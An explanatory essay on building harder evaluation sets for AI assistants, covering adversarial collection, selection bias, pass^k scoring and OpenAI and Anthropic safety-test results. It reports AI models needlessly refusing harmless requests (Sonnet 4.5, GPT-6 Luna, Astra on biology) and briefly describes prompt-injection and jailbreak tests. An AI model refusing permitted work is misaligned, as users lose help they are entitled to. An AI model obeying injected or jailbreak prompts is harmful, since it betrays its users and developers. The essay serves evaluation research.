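The support company needs more long conversations and some new ones with returning customers. Its engineers could take these from complaints, write them by hand, pick them out of a large pool of old conversations or have a language model produce them. They could also keep the same tasks and score them more strictly. They want a *harder tier*, a group of tasks that the current assistant fails often enough for a change in its ability to show. Tasks it passes half the time are the most informative, but the pass rate doesn't need to be exactly 50%. Under the Rasch formula, a task that the assistant passes 20% or 80% of the time gives 64% as much information as one it passes half the time.

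### Collecting failures from real use

Anthropic advises teams with a live product to draw new tasks from their bug tracker and support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most. At the support company, an engineer might start with a conversation in which a customer asked for a refund on one item, an exchange on another and a new delivery address, but got only the refund. The engineer restores the order records to their state before the conversation, removes the customer's personal details, and writes instructions for a language model to play the customer. After the simulated conversation, the grader checks that the records show one refund, one exchange, one new address and no other changes.

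Tasks like these are relevant to customers from the start, but they only cover what customers already try. Bowman and Dahl (2021) point out in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that questions from a product's users reflect what those users think the product can do. Customers who have learned that the assistant can't handle two orders at once will stop asking it to, and the company will collect no failures of that kind.

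Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* describes how the company Greptile used 50 historical bug fixes to test programs that review proposed changes to software. Greptile traced each bug back to the change that had introduced it and checked whether a reviewing program would have caught it there. The bugs are real, but Qodo, a competitor, objects that such tests often contain only one known bug per change.

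### Writing tasks that defeat the current model

Before chatbots, researchers often tested language models on *natural language inference* (NLI). The model reads a passage and decides whether a further statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. By 2019 the best models scored above 90% on SNLI, a well-known set of such questions. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, therefore paid people to write statements that one particular model would get wrong. They worked in rounds:

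1. A writer received a passage, usually from Wikipedia, and one of the three labels, and wrote a statement to fit that label.
2. The model classified the statement immediately. If it was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the statement, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. The researchers threw out statements that remained in dispute.
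4. The researchers set aside a test set of confirmed model errors, trained a stronger model on the remaining examples, and made it the target of the next round.

According to one passage, melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A writer claimed that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat, and the model labeled this claim correct.

The writers' job became harder with each round. On Wikipedia passages, the share of statements that produced a confirmed model error fell from 18% to 8% and then to 7%. The average time needed to produce a confirmed error rose from just over three minutes in the first round to more than five and a half in the third.

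Tasks written this way typically fit the model they were written against too closely. BERT, the target of the first round, scores 0% on that round's test because the test contains only its errors. RoBERTa, a related model with the same training data for the task, scores 47.6%, although the two are only about a point apart on SNLI. Much of the first round's difficulty was therefore specific to BERT. In later rounds the researchers switched at random between several versions of the target model so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single version.

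In September 2020 Facebook's AI researchers opened this kind of testing to the public with Dynabench, a website where people try to fool current models. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) claimed that how easily people fool a model indicates its quality better than a fixed test does. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reported on the first four projects, which covered natural language inference (NLI), question answering, hate speech and positive or negative sentiment. Confirmed model errors made up 33% to 44% of the examples. An example for Adversarial NLI had cost about $1 to write and check, compared with 50 to 64 cents for older NLI sets.

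Two of the project's techniques would suit a company. In the sentiment project, writers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied examples than those who wrote from scratch. In the hate speech project, writers often made the smallest edit that would reverse the correct answer. A support engineer could do the same by changing a return in a test case from day 29 to day 31 under a 30-day policy.

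MLCommons, an industry consortium, later took over Dynabench, whose users had contributed more than 500,000 examples. Adversarial NLI remained difficult after most developers had stopped paying attention to it. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that the best of six models still scored below 70% on Adversarial NLI's hardest round, but reached 80 to 90% on some other NLI sets. Yet among the papers that introduced major language models, only GPT-3's had reported a score on an NLI test. The six were base models, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's assistants would perform.

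Akhtar and colleagues name Dynabench among the designs that seem to resist saturation, although this impression comes from a few cases. Adversarial NLI has also lasted a long time, but a test would probably last longer anyway once developers stopped optimising for it.

### Filtering a large pool

A company with a year of stored conversations can find hard ones for a test by running the current assistant on 10,000 of them and keeping the ones it fails. The AFLite algorithm is a more elaborate version of this. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of the data, using the internal representations that one model, the *adversary*, computes for each question. It then removes the questions that most of these classifiers answer correctly, and repeats the process until few questions qualify for removal.

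In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to four test sets with 18 different adversaries. The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model, and stronger adversaries generally made them harder still. On MNLI, another NLI set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, while guessing would have scored about 33%.

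However, the ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and all but the weakest models fell several places on tests for which they had been the adversary. Some of this change is noise. On the MNLI questions that survived the strongest filters, scores were between 35% and 45%, with most models close to chance, so a few questions could change the order.

In the filtered sets, human annotators had also disagreed about the correct answer to more of the questions. A company's filter will have the same problem, because an assistant nearly always fails a task with a faulty grader. Suppose that 1% of the 10,000 conversations have graders that reject every answer, and the assistant fails 2% of the others. The filter keeps 100 faulty tasks and 198 sound ones, so about a third of the new tier is faulty. Somebody has to read every task the filter keeps to find the faulty ones.

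### Selection bias in tests built from failures

A task can also get through the filter because the assistant happened to fail it once. Suppose the company has 1,000 candidate tasks. The assistant passes 500 easy ones 95% of the time and 500 difficult ones 50% of the time. The engineers run each task once and keep the failures, which come to about 25 easy tasks and 250 difficult ones. The assistant's score on this new tier is 0%, since it failed every task in it. When the engineers run the same assistant on the same tasks again, it passes nearly all of the easy ones and about half of the difficult ones, which raises its score to about 54%.

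An engineer who had edited the prompt between the two runs would probably credit the edit. The bias can even hide a regression. If the edit had cut the pass rate on the difficult tasks from 50% to 30%, the score would still have risen from 0% to 36%.

Repeated trials give a better selection. If the engineers run every candidate eight times and keep those with at least three failures, they get about 428 of the difficult tasks and only 3 of the easy ones. They also need a *fresh baseline*, which they get by discarding the selection trials and rerunning the old version on the tasks they kept. In this example, the pass rate is 45% in the selection trials and 50% in the fresh ones. That gap is much smaller than before, but a team could still mistake it for progress.

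Neither remedy helps when the old model has weaknesses that the new one doesn't share. Suppose each model fails a tenth of all conversations, with no overlap between the two sets. On a test built from the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one 100%, though customers would see as many failures as before. Bowman and Dahl warn that models score higher on such tests for being different rather than better. This is the worse kind of error for a company looking for regressions, because it makes a change of model look safe.

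The company can reduce the problem by filtering with several models. It might run the current assistant, an earlier version and a rival's model, and keep the tasks that at least two of them fail. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining several adversaries. They warn that this takes far more resources and would not fix the excess of disputed questions, which appeared with every adversary they tried.

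### Having a model write or rewrite tasks

The easiest way to use a language model to build a harder test is to keep an existing task and its grader but make the conditions harder. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this. The tester can reword the instructions, for example by asking to end a plan instead of cancelling a subscription. The tester can also change the format of the data that tools return, such as the order of fields or the style of dates. Third, the tester can make the tools time out and return errors. In each case, the score is the pass rate under the new conditions divided by the ordinary pass rate, capped at 1.

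The paper combines these measures with others, such as how consistently a model behaves over repeated runs. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, this combined measure of reliability improved much less over two years than accuracy did. That suggests a suite with a near-perfect score may still be informative when run under worse conditions. Small suites will exaggerate how fragile an assistant is, though, because the result is capped at 1 and random variation can only lower it.

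A rewritten task can also have a different correct answer from the original. If the rewrite leaves the purchase date out of a refund request, a good assistant should ask for the date, but the old grader may still require an immediate refund.

A model can also produce the difficult part of the task itself. Qodo's *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review* describes a test in which a language model plants defects in real software:

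1. Qodo's staff extracted the coding rules of several open-source projects, using a language model and human checkers.
2. They collected changes that these projects had accepted and had not needed to undo or repair soon afterwards.
3. A language model edited the changes so that they broke some of these rules but still worked.
4. One to three real bugs then went into each change, such as a mishandled error or a failure in an unusual case.
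5. Qodo checked the results twice and added any natural defects it found to the answer key.

The finished test has 580 defects in 100 changes. Its main advantage is that the testers know most of the right answers in advance, because they planted the defects. Qodo's own review program did best of the eight compared, with an F1 score of 60.1%, so the test was hard enough to leave plenty of room for improvement. (F1 combines the share of defects that a program finds with the share of its comments that are correct, and is low if either is low.)

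The ranking deserves less trust than the method because Qodo designed the test, ran it and won it, and another language model judged which comments counted as correct. Qodo also admits that planted defects may not match the mistakes developers naturally make, in which case a reviewer could score higher on the test without becoming more useful at work. Akhtar and colleagues found little saturation so far among benchmarks that a model had written entirely, but these are too new to know how long they will stay unsaturated.

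### Longer and multi-turn tasks

Longer tasks can make a test much more sensitive. Qodo saw the gains of Opus 4.5 only after it switched to longer coding tests, according to Anthropic, which gives no scores from before or after the switch. This example concerns an improvement, but a test that can't detect improvement on long tasks probably can't detect decline either.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests assistants on customer service, using a pattern that many later tests follow. A language model plays a customer, using instructions the assistant can't see. The assistant has tools and a written company policy. When the conversation ends, the grader compares the company's database with the one correct final state, and checks that the assistant told the customer anything they needed to know.

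In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 tasks for shops, travel, car insurance and staff support. The simulated customer holds back some facts until the assistant asks for them. A task passes only if the assistant makes every required change to the records and no others. Claude Opus 5, the best of 18 models, passed 66.5% of trials. Many failed trials ended normally after a series of valid actions, so a company that monitored only error messages would have missed them. The simulated customers cooperate throughout and never change their minds, so real customers can be harder to help.

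*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the benchmark firm Artificial Analysis replaced the programming test SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in two of its rankings. DeepSWE's tasks need about 5.5 times as much code to solve, and its prompts are shorter. But it has only 113 tasks, so with one trial per task, a score of 50% has a standard error of 4.7 points. Long tasks are often scarce because they take so much work to write. Experts spent more than 40 hours on each task in another programming test, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. A long task also gives its author more chances to leave something ambiguous.

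### Stricter scoring

A team can make a test harder without changing its tasks by requiring the assistant to succeed at each one several times in a row. Yao and colleagues introduced *pass^k* ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k trials at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. In their tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of single trials at retail tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

To estimate pass^k, the team runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. For each task the estimate is

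C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. If the assistant passes nine trials out of ten and k is 8, the estimate is 9/45, or 20%. Simply raising 90% to the eighth power would give 43%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formula assumes earlier trials don't affect later ones. The support company therefore has to reset its order records each time, or the assistant will find that the customer already has the refund.

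The measure magnifies small declines. If an assistant's success rate per trial falls from 99% to 97%, its pass^8 falls from 92% to 78%. But pass^8 also varies much more from run to run. This table compares the two ways of scoring the same 400 trials, eight on each of 50 equally difficult tasks.

| Scoring rule | Before | After | Drop (points) | Standard deviation of the difference (points) | Signal-to-noise ratio |
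|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials passed | 99% | 97% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.03 |
| pass^8 | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 | 6.9 | 2.00 |

Under either rule, the ratio is about 0.28 times the square root of the number of tasks. The drop of 14 points is no easier to distinguish from chance than the drop of 2 points, because both come from the same failed trials. The same holds for a long task that strings together eight unrelated requests and passes only if all eight succeed. Long tasks provide new information when they require something that short ones don't, such as remembering an earlier answer.

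When tasks differ in difficulty, pass^k gives information about reliability that the average doesn't. Li and colleagues ran every task 20 times, and Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of trials. If it had had that same chance on every task, it would have passed all 20 trials on practically none of them. Its pass^20 was 47.5%, so it handled nearly half the tasks reliably and struggled mostly with the rest. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, passed 51.7% of trials and solved 89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 10.9%. Customers would find the smaller model far less dependable than the 15-point gap between the two averages suggests.

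Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from accuracy. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of trials passed, and then average over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the assistant always passes or always fails it, and 0 if it passes exactly half the time. With few trials, the measure overestimates consistency. Over five trials, a task with a true 50% chance of success scores 0.2 on average rather than 0, because the share passed varies by chance.

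A scoring rule can also be so strict that most agents score at or near zero. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, requires every decision to be correct in all three attempts. On one group of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents scored zero and the best scored 11%. The agents that scored zero could get considerably worse at such tasks and their scores would not change.

Adding a new check to a task tests something the old grader ignored, which demanding repeated success does not do. The support company's graders missed two wrong delivery dates, and a check on dates would catch similar errors. Li and colleagues fail a task if any check fails. Anthropic prefers partial credit, since an assistant that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. A company can record the result of each check and calculate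 both scores.

### The dispute over adversarial tests

Researchers disagree about whether tests built from a model's failures measure anything useful. Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting these failures is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good test. Such a test can leave out every skill the target model has mastered, even skills users depend on daily. They would rather keep ordinary test sets and make them larger, harder and more accurate. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that adversarial examples may give too much weight to rare events, and that their writers may concentrate on a few of the model's weaknesses. Phang and colleagues' results support the complaint that such tests penalise the model they target. They also saw signs of this in Adversarial NLI, where RoBERTa scored well below chance in the two rounds that had targeted it.

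Kiela and colleagues defend the method by arguing that ordinary tests overstate what models can do. Models that scored better than humans on those tests still failed simple examples that people wrote to challenge them. They also argue that the worst case matters more than the average one in critical systems. They concede that unnatural data is "a real risk" and recommend combining adversarial examples with natural ones. They also recommend using several kinds of model as targets and continuing to run the tests from earlier rounds.

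Random samples usually miss rare faults. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 500 has only a 5% chance of including an affected conversation, yet a product with a million conversations a day would have 100 affected conversations daily. An engineer who suspects the fault can write a task to test for it in an afternoon.

But the critics are right that the score on such tasks doesn't measure how often customers encounter failures. An assistant that fails 40% of the harder tier doesn't necessarily fail 40% of customers, or even 40% of customers with difficult problems. This matters less for catching regressions, where the company compares two versions on the same tasks. Keeping the old suite also addresses the concern about lost coverage. The bias against the target model is a more serious problem, because it can make the next version look better than it is. A company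 that builds its harder tier entirely from the current assistant's failures risks this bias every time it changes models.

### What a good harder task needs

A harder task must still be solvable. Anthropic suggests asking whether experts in the subject could pass it, and revising the task if they couldn't. An impossible task lowers the score as a difficult one does, but it can't reveal a regression because the assistant already fails it every time.

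The task also has to be unambiguous, so that two experts working separately would reach the same verdict on any output. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, required a script but didn't specify where to save it, even though the grader checked one particular location. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguities by running each of their retail tasks more than 40 times and examining those with low success rates. They rewrote the customer's instructions until only one outcome was correct.

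Harder tests should be difficult in ways that matter to users. An engineer can make almost any assistant fail with a test customer who speaks in riddles and wants to combine six discount codes, but the company loses nothing if the assistant gets worse at handling such a customer. The three-request complaint is a better model because requests of that kind make up nearly half of the company's complaints.

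Finally, the assistant should fail for the right reason, and someone has to read the record of the trial to confirm that it did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found tasks in one of its tests where the instructions were to reach a certain score but the grader required the model to exceed it. Claude followed the instructions and failed, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. In a successor to τ-bench, Opus 4.5 failed a flight booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the official answer. If a team kept this task as an example of weakness, a new version that missed the loophole and gave the customer the worse result would count as an improvement.

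## OpenAI's and Anthropic's harder safety tests

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it gives harmful help to users who ask for it, and they publish the results in a *system card*, a report on the model's tests and risks. OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models were passing nearly all of the older safety tests, and both added harder ones. The scores in their system cards show how well the harder tests detect changes that the saturated ones miss.

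### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks

In December 2024, OpenAI's system card for o1 already reported results on both a Standard and a Challenging set of requests that a model should refuse. In 2025 the company added another set, the *Production Benchmarks*. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes them as conversations that resemble real use more closely, with many turns and less straightforward requests. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI made the change because the Standard tests had become "relatively saturated".

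OpenAI built the new set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. A grader checks each answer against the company's content policies, and the score is the share of answers that don't break them. Because the set started from older models' failures, it somewhat favours newer ones.

Results for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were early evidence that the Production Benchmarks were more sensitive than the Standard set. On the Standard set, both models generally scored within one or two points of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI reports that they tended to do significantly better than o4-mini on the Production Benchmarks, although the smaller one did worse on requests for help with violent wrongdoing.

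That was mostly an improvement, but the set soon showed declines too. In August 2025, the GPT-5 card reported statistically significant declines from GPT-4o in two categories for gpt-5-main, the version that answers without long reasoning. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* shows that some scores recovered in the October version of GPT-5. The score on sexual or exploitative content, for example, rose from 78.5% to 91.0%. The card for the next model, GPT-5.1, lists lower scores for the reasoning version than for its predecessor in at least seven categories. The largest drop was in harassment, from 81.5% to 74.7%.

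### A decline that the harder test caught

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant with GPT-5.3 Instant using the exact McNemar test. ChatGPT uses the Instant models for quick answers.

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | Change (points) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 86.7% | 70.3% | −16.4 | Yes |
| Hate | 90.4% | 82.7% | −7.7 | No |
| Extremism | 100% | 94.3% | −5.7 | No |
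| Sexual content | 85.7% | 80.6% | −5.1 | Yes |
| Sexual content involving minors | 84.5% | 81.0% | −3.5 | No |
| Self-harm | 88.4% | 87.8% | −0.6 | No |
| Violent wrongdoing | 92.5% | 93.4% | +0.9 | No |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 92.7% | 95.7% | +3.0 | No |

The 7.7-point drop on hate was not significant, but the smaller drop on sexual content was. Significance depends on how many results change between the two models, and some categories have very few prompts. Every extremism score in OpenAI's cards of May, July and August 2026 equals a whole number of passes out of 53, so that category almost certainly has 53 prompts. GPT-5.5 Instant failed three of them and its predecessor failed none. A significant drop would have required at least five new failures, which would have lowered the score to 90.6%.

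A rerun can move the extremism score by that much. In the August card, GPT-5.3 Instant scores 94.3%, the same as GPT-5.5 Instant did in May. The graders may have changed in between, but either way a difference of three prompts is weak evidence about the model. A harder test set can still have too few prompts. The Production Benchmarks can detect a large decline in the gore score but can barely detect a moderate one in the extremism score.

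OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant despite both significant declines. The company pointed out that it has a separate filter for graphic sexual content, and extra protections for users it believes are under 18. Later scores for the Instant series appear in the company's August update card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026):

| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
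|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 81.2% | 60.4% | 79.7% | 82.7% | 76.5% |
| Sexual content | 88.8% | 83.6% | 98.9% | 97.0% | 91.4% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 87.2% | 82.9% | 99.1% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Self-harm | 84.6% | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 93.4% |

The May update reversed the declines, at least on this set. The next model did significantly worse than the June update on gore and sexual content. A saturated suite would have shown none of these changes, so these two tables are the best evidence that the harder tests restored sensitivity.

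### What the hard cases say about ordinary use

These scores don't estimate how often ChatGPT misbehaves. OpenAI says repeatedly in its system cards that the error rates don't represent average traffic, and it has begun to publish figures that come closer to doing so. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and graded the results automatically. It estimated that more than 99.9% of answers in every category were acceptable.

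Detecting a small increase in bad answers takes a very large random sample of traffic. On violent and gory content, the score on the hard set fell from 90.9% to 83.1% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the estimated rate of bad answers in ordinary traffic rose from 10.8 to 13.3 per 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, OpenAI would need a separate random sample of roughly 2.4 million conversations for each version.

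But the two measures often disagreed. Eight categories changed on both. In four, including hate and harassment, the new model did worse on the hard cases but better in the traffic estimate. The directions matched in the other four, as many as would be expected by chance. The comparison is a bit unfair to the hard set, because most of its changes were within the noise. OpenAI called only two of the hard-set changes significant, the improvements on nonviolent wrongdoing and self-harm, and the traffic estimate also improved in both categories.

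OpenAI's hard test set and its simulated traffic showed different problems in GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. OpenAI simulated both the old and the new model on the same kind of traffic, which removes some of the distortions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that disallowed sexual content rose by 40% in the simulation, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, one of only two significant changes. On the hard set, called the Production Benchmarks, the sexual content score barely moved (94.4% to 94.8%), but the gore score fell from 80.0% to 70.8%. Gore did not change significantly in the simulation.

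Chance could explain some of this. OpenAI used a 10% threshold and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear significant. The new model may also have gotten worse at handling ordinary requests for sexual content, which a set of unusually difficult requests wouldn't cover.

Online trials may not settle such disagreements either. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than the June update on simulated long conversations about self-harm, with the share of acceptable messages falling from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers in its online experiments and promised to investigate the disparity. But if such answers are as rare as the company estimated in March, about 2.7 per 100,000, the online result is weak reassurance. In a trial with 100,000 answers, a doubling of the rate would mean five or six bad answers instead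 of about three.

### How quickly the new tests filled up

The Production Benchmarks have saturated unevenly. This table shows the reasoning models' scores, all taken from the July 2026 card because OpenAI's measurements change between cards. For example, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 83.7% on nonviolent wrongdoing in March and 99.0% in July.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
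|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 99.0% | 99.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 95.5% | 97.5% | 97.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 96.2% |
| Hate | 80.8% | 92.7% | 94.3% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 96.1% | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.5% |
| Gore | 80.0% | 87.7% | 83.1% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
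| Sexual content involving minors | 91.6% | 94.8% | 96.6% | 93.8% | 97.3% |
| Plain average | 91.6% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 93.1% | 93.0% |

Scores for nonviolent wrongdoing are saturated, and the last two models score close to the maximum on hate. However, the average score has not risen since GPT-5.2, and the score for gore has fallen. A task that a model passes 94% of the time is still useful, because by the Rasch formula it gives nearly six times as much information about a small loss of ability as a task passed 99% of the time.

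OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) keeps the Production Benchmarks and reports that Astra did at least about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol across all its safety evaluations. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the card, judges gore the only category of these tests that is not saturated, and adds that its author doesn't care about gore. If that is right, the benchmarks were useful for testing OpenAI's strongest model for little more than a year. They may stay useful longer for the smaller and faster models, which most people use.

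Other replacement tests saturated much faster. In one OpenAI test, written partly because earlier tests had saturated, a simulated user talks to the model at length about mental health. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 81.8% on it, and OpenAI reported in May that the next version scored 100%. OpenAI also dropped two tests of *prompt injection*, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the assistant reads, because recent models had saturated them. It switched to attacks from an automated attacker that it had introduced in the July card. By September, the share of hidden attacks that failed had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%. On a related test, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions, Astra scored 99.99%, and OpenAI called that test saturated as well.

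Training on similar material probably speeds this up. OpenAI trains its models against automated attackers from the same family as those it tests them with. For a test of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, it collected attacks that other models had generated to defeat earlier GPT models. In the high-risk biology category, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of these attacks and the newer Astra refused 97.3%. With scores this close to 0% and 100%, the set is poor at measuring a small change in either model.

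OpenAI says the low scores are expected because the prompts targeted earlier models. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* makes the same point, saying that Astra got to "move last". To reduce this advantage, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. This addresses memorised attacks, but those prompts still targeted the older models. Astra also improved against attackers that adapt during a conversation, though the commentary says its score there is still far from perfect. A test whose attackers respond to the model is harder to saturate than a fixed list of prompts.

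### A score that stayed high while others fell

Easier and harder tests usually differ in several ways at once. HealthBench allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI reports several variants of it. The test is a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI uses to measure both safety and quality, and a grader checks each answer against criteria written for that conversation. Models score about 95% on the Consensus variant, about 50 to 58% on the main test, and 20 to 37% on the Hard variant. This table gives the length-adjusted changes in score from the August and September cards.

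| Variant | GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | +0.8 | +0.7 |
| Main test | +3.6 | −3.8 |
| Hard | +8.5 | −3.0 |

The Consensus score, the variant nearest its ceiling, shows two small improvements, while the other two variants show a substantial gain followed by a loss. OpenAI connects the loss with much shorter answers (about 45% shorter on the main test), which covered fewer of the details on the graders' lists. It is debatable whether the shorter answers are worse for patients, and the length adjustment was less reliable for answers that short. Still, the model's behaviour changed a good deal, and someone who followed only the Consensus score would have seen just another small improvement.

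The Hard variant did not detect the decline better than the main test. That fits the Rasch formula, since scores of 33% and 57% are both far from the ends of the scale.

### Anthropic's 140,000 generated prompts

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the company's single-turn safety tests as nearly saturated but still useful for spotting clear regressions. In each test, the model receives one request and a grader judges its answer. The tests include harmful requests, which the model should not help with, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which it should answer. Anthropic added 140,000 generated prompts, meant to be harder, to a handwritten set of 6,000.

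A harmless request is harder for a model to judge when it sounds alarming. In an invented example, a user asks which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. In a harder version, the manager of a hospital laundry explains in technical language that the staff need a notice listing every pair of products that gives off toxic gas. Both requests are equally innocent, but an overcautious model is more likely to refuse the second. Harmful requests become harder when they are rewritten to make the harm less obvious.

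The card allows a direct comparison for prompts in English.

| Measure | Handwritten set | Generated set |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: Opus 4.6 responds safely | 99.11% | 99.18% |
| Harmless requests: Sonnet 4.5 refuses | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Harmless requests: Opus 4.6 refuses | 0.37% | 0.04% |

On harmful requests, the new set was no harder for Opus 4.6 than the old one. A capable model may still recognize a harmful request after it has been rewritten, or the rewriting may also have made some requests less dangerous. The company now had many more prompts of about the same difficulty.

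The larger number of prompts still helps. At a pass rate around 99%, a suite needs about 25 times as many tasks to match the sensitivity of one that the model passes half the time, and 140,000 is about 23 times 6,000. Anthropic therefore gained roughly the sensitivity of 6,000 properly difficult prompts, provided the generated ones are independent of each other. If many are variations on one request, the gain is smaller. The larger set also requires generating and grading about 23 times as many answers.

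On harmless requests, the new set reversed the order of the models. On the old set, Opus 4.6 refused about nine times as often as Sonnet 4.5, though both refused so rarely that few users would have cared. On the new set, Sonnet 4.5 refused one request in twelve and Opus 4.6 one in 2,500. A developer relying on the old results would have expected slightly more needless refusals after switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and would have had no warning of a large increase after switching back.

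The two sets also cover different topics, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Sonnet 4.5 could be weak in a subject that the handwritten set hardly covers. Comparing refusals topic by topic would distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the new set exposed a serious fault in Sonnet 4.5 that was not apparent from its score of 0.04%.

The difficulty of a test set also depends on the model. The generated harmless prompts were much harder than the handwritten ones for Sonnet 4.5 but easier for Opus 4.6. Long explanations may make one model more likely to answer, because they give a reason for the request, and make another more likely to refuse. A company that tries its harder tier only on last year's model could conclude that the tier leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, then find that the current model passes everything.

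The new set is also so large that very small differences can be statistically significant. Anthropic found a significant gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but attributed it to the large sample and saw no practical difference in how the models behaved. If one model fails 0.2% of harmful requests and another fails 0.3%, the gap is 0.8 standard errors with 3,000 prompts each, which is not significant. With 70,000 prompts each, the same gap is 3.7 standard errors and highly significant. A company with a very large suite therefore has to decide in advance how big a decline matters, or it will spend its time investigating significant changes that no user could detect.

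OpenAI's method avoided the problem that Anthropic had with harmful requests because it started from conversations that OpenAI's models had handled badly, but this biased the test against those models. Generated prompts are cheaper to produce and don't have to target a particular model, but their difficulty is unknown until it is measured. Developers can measure it by running the current model and at least one other on the old and new prompts, within the same language and topic, and comparing the failure rates before announcing that the new set is harder.

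### Testing for too many refusals

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test made only of harmful requests. Tests of needless refusal catch this, but they also need hard cases. With Anthropic's old test set, a developer could have made Sonnet 4.5 much more cautious about harmless requests that sound alarming and seen almost no change in either score.

OpenAI now plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones. Astra improved on both. OpenAI warns that some of the high jailbreak-resistance scores of GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family, may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Jailbreak scores alone would not reveal such a tendency.

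An outside test in the same card found a drawback to Astra too. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, sent Astra two groups of biology requests with OpenAI's safeguards switched on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%, so needless refusals rose from about one in 100 to almost one in 20. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's chart, which covers many subjects and may not include the same safeguards. But the new version was worse for biologists with ordinary questions, and a test with only harmful requests would have missed this.

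## Keeping scores comparable when tests are added or replaced

Suppose a company's suite has 400 easy conversations, and the assistant passes 396 of them, or 99%. The engineers add 100 hard conversations, and it passes 40 of those. Its overall score is now 436 out of 500, or 87.2%. The assistant hasn't changed, but a manager who looks only at the overall score will think it got much worse. Conversely, if the assistant does get worse in the same week that the hard conversations are added, the engineers may blame the whole drop on the new conversations.

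### Changed baselines in system cards

AI developers face this problem when they compare a new model with earlier ones on tests that have since changed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported that the model refused 0.23% of harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.6, gives 0.83% for Opus 4.5 and 0.68% for Opus 4.6. Readers who compared the two launch figures would conclude that needless refusals had tripled, when they had fallen slightly on the same test.

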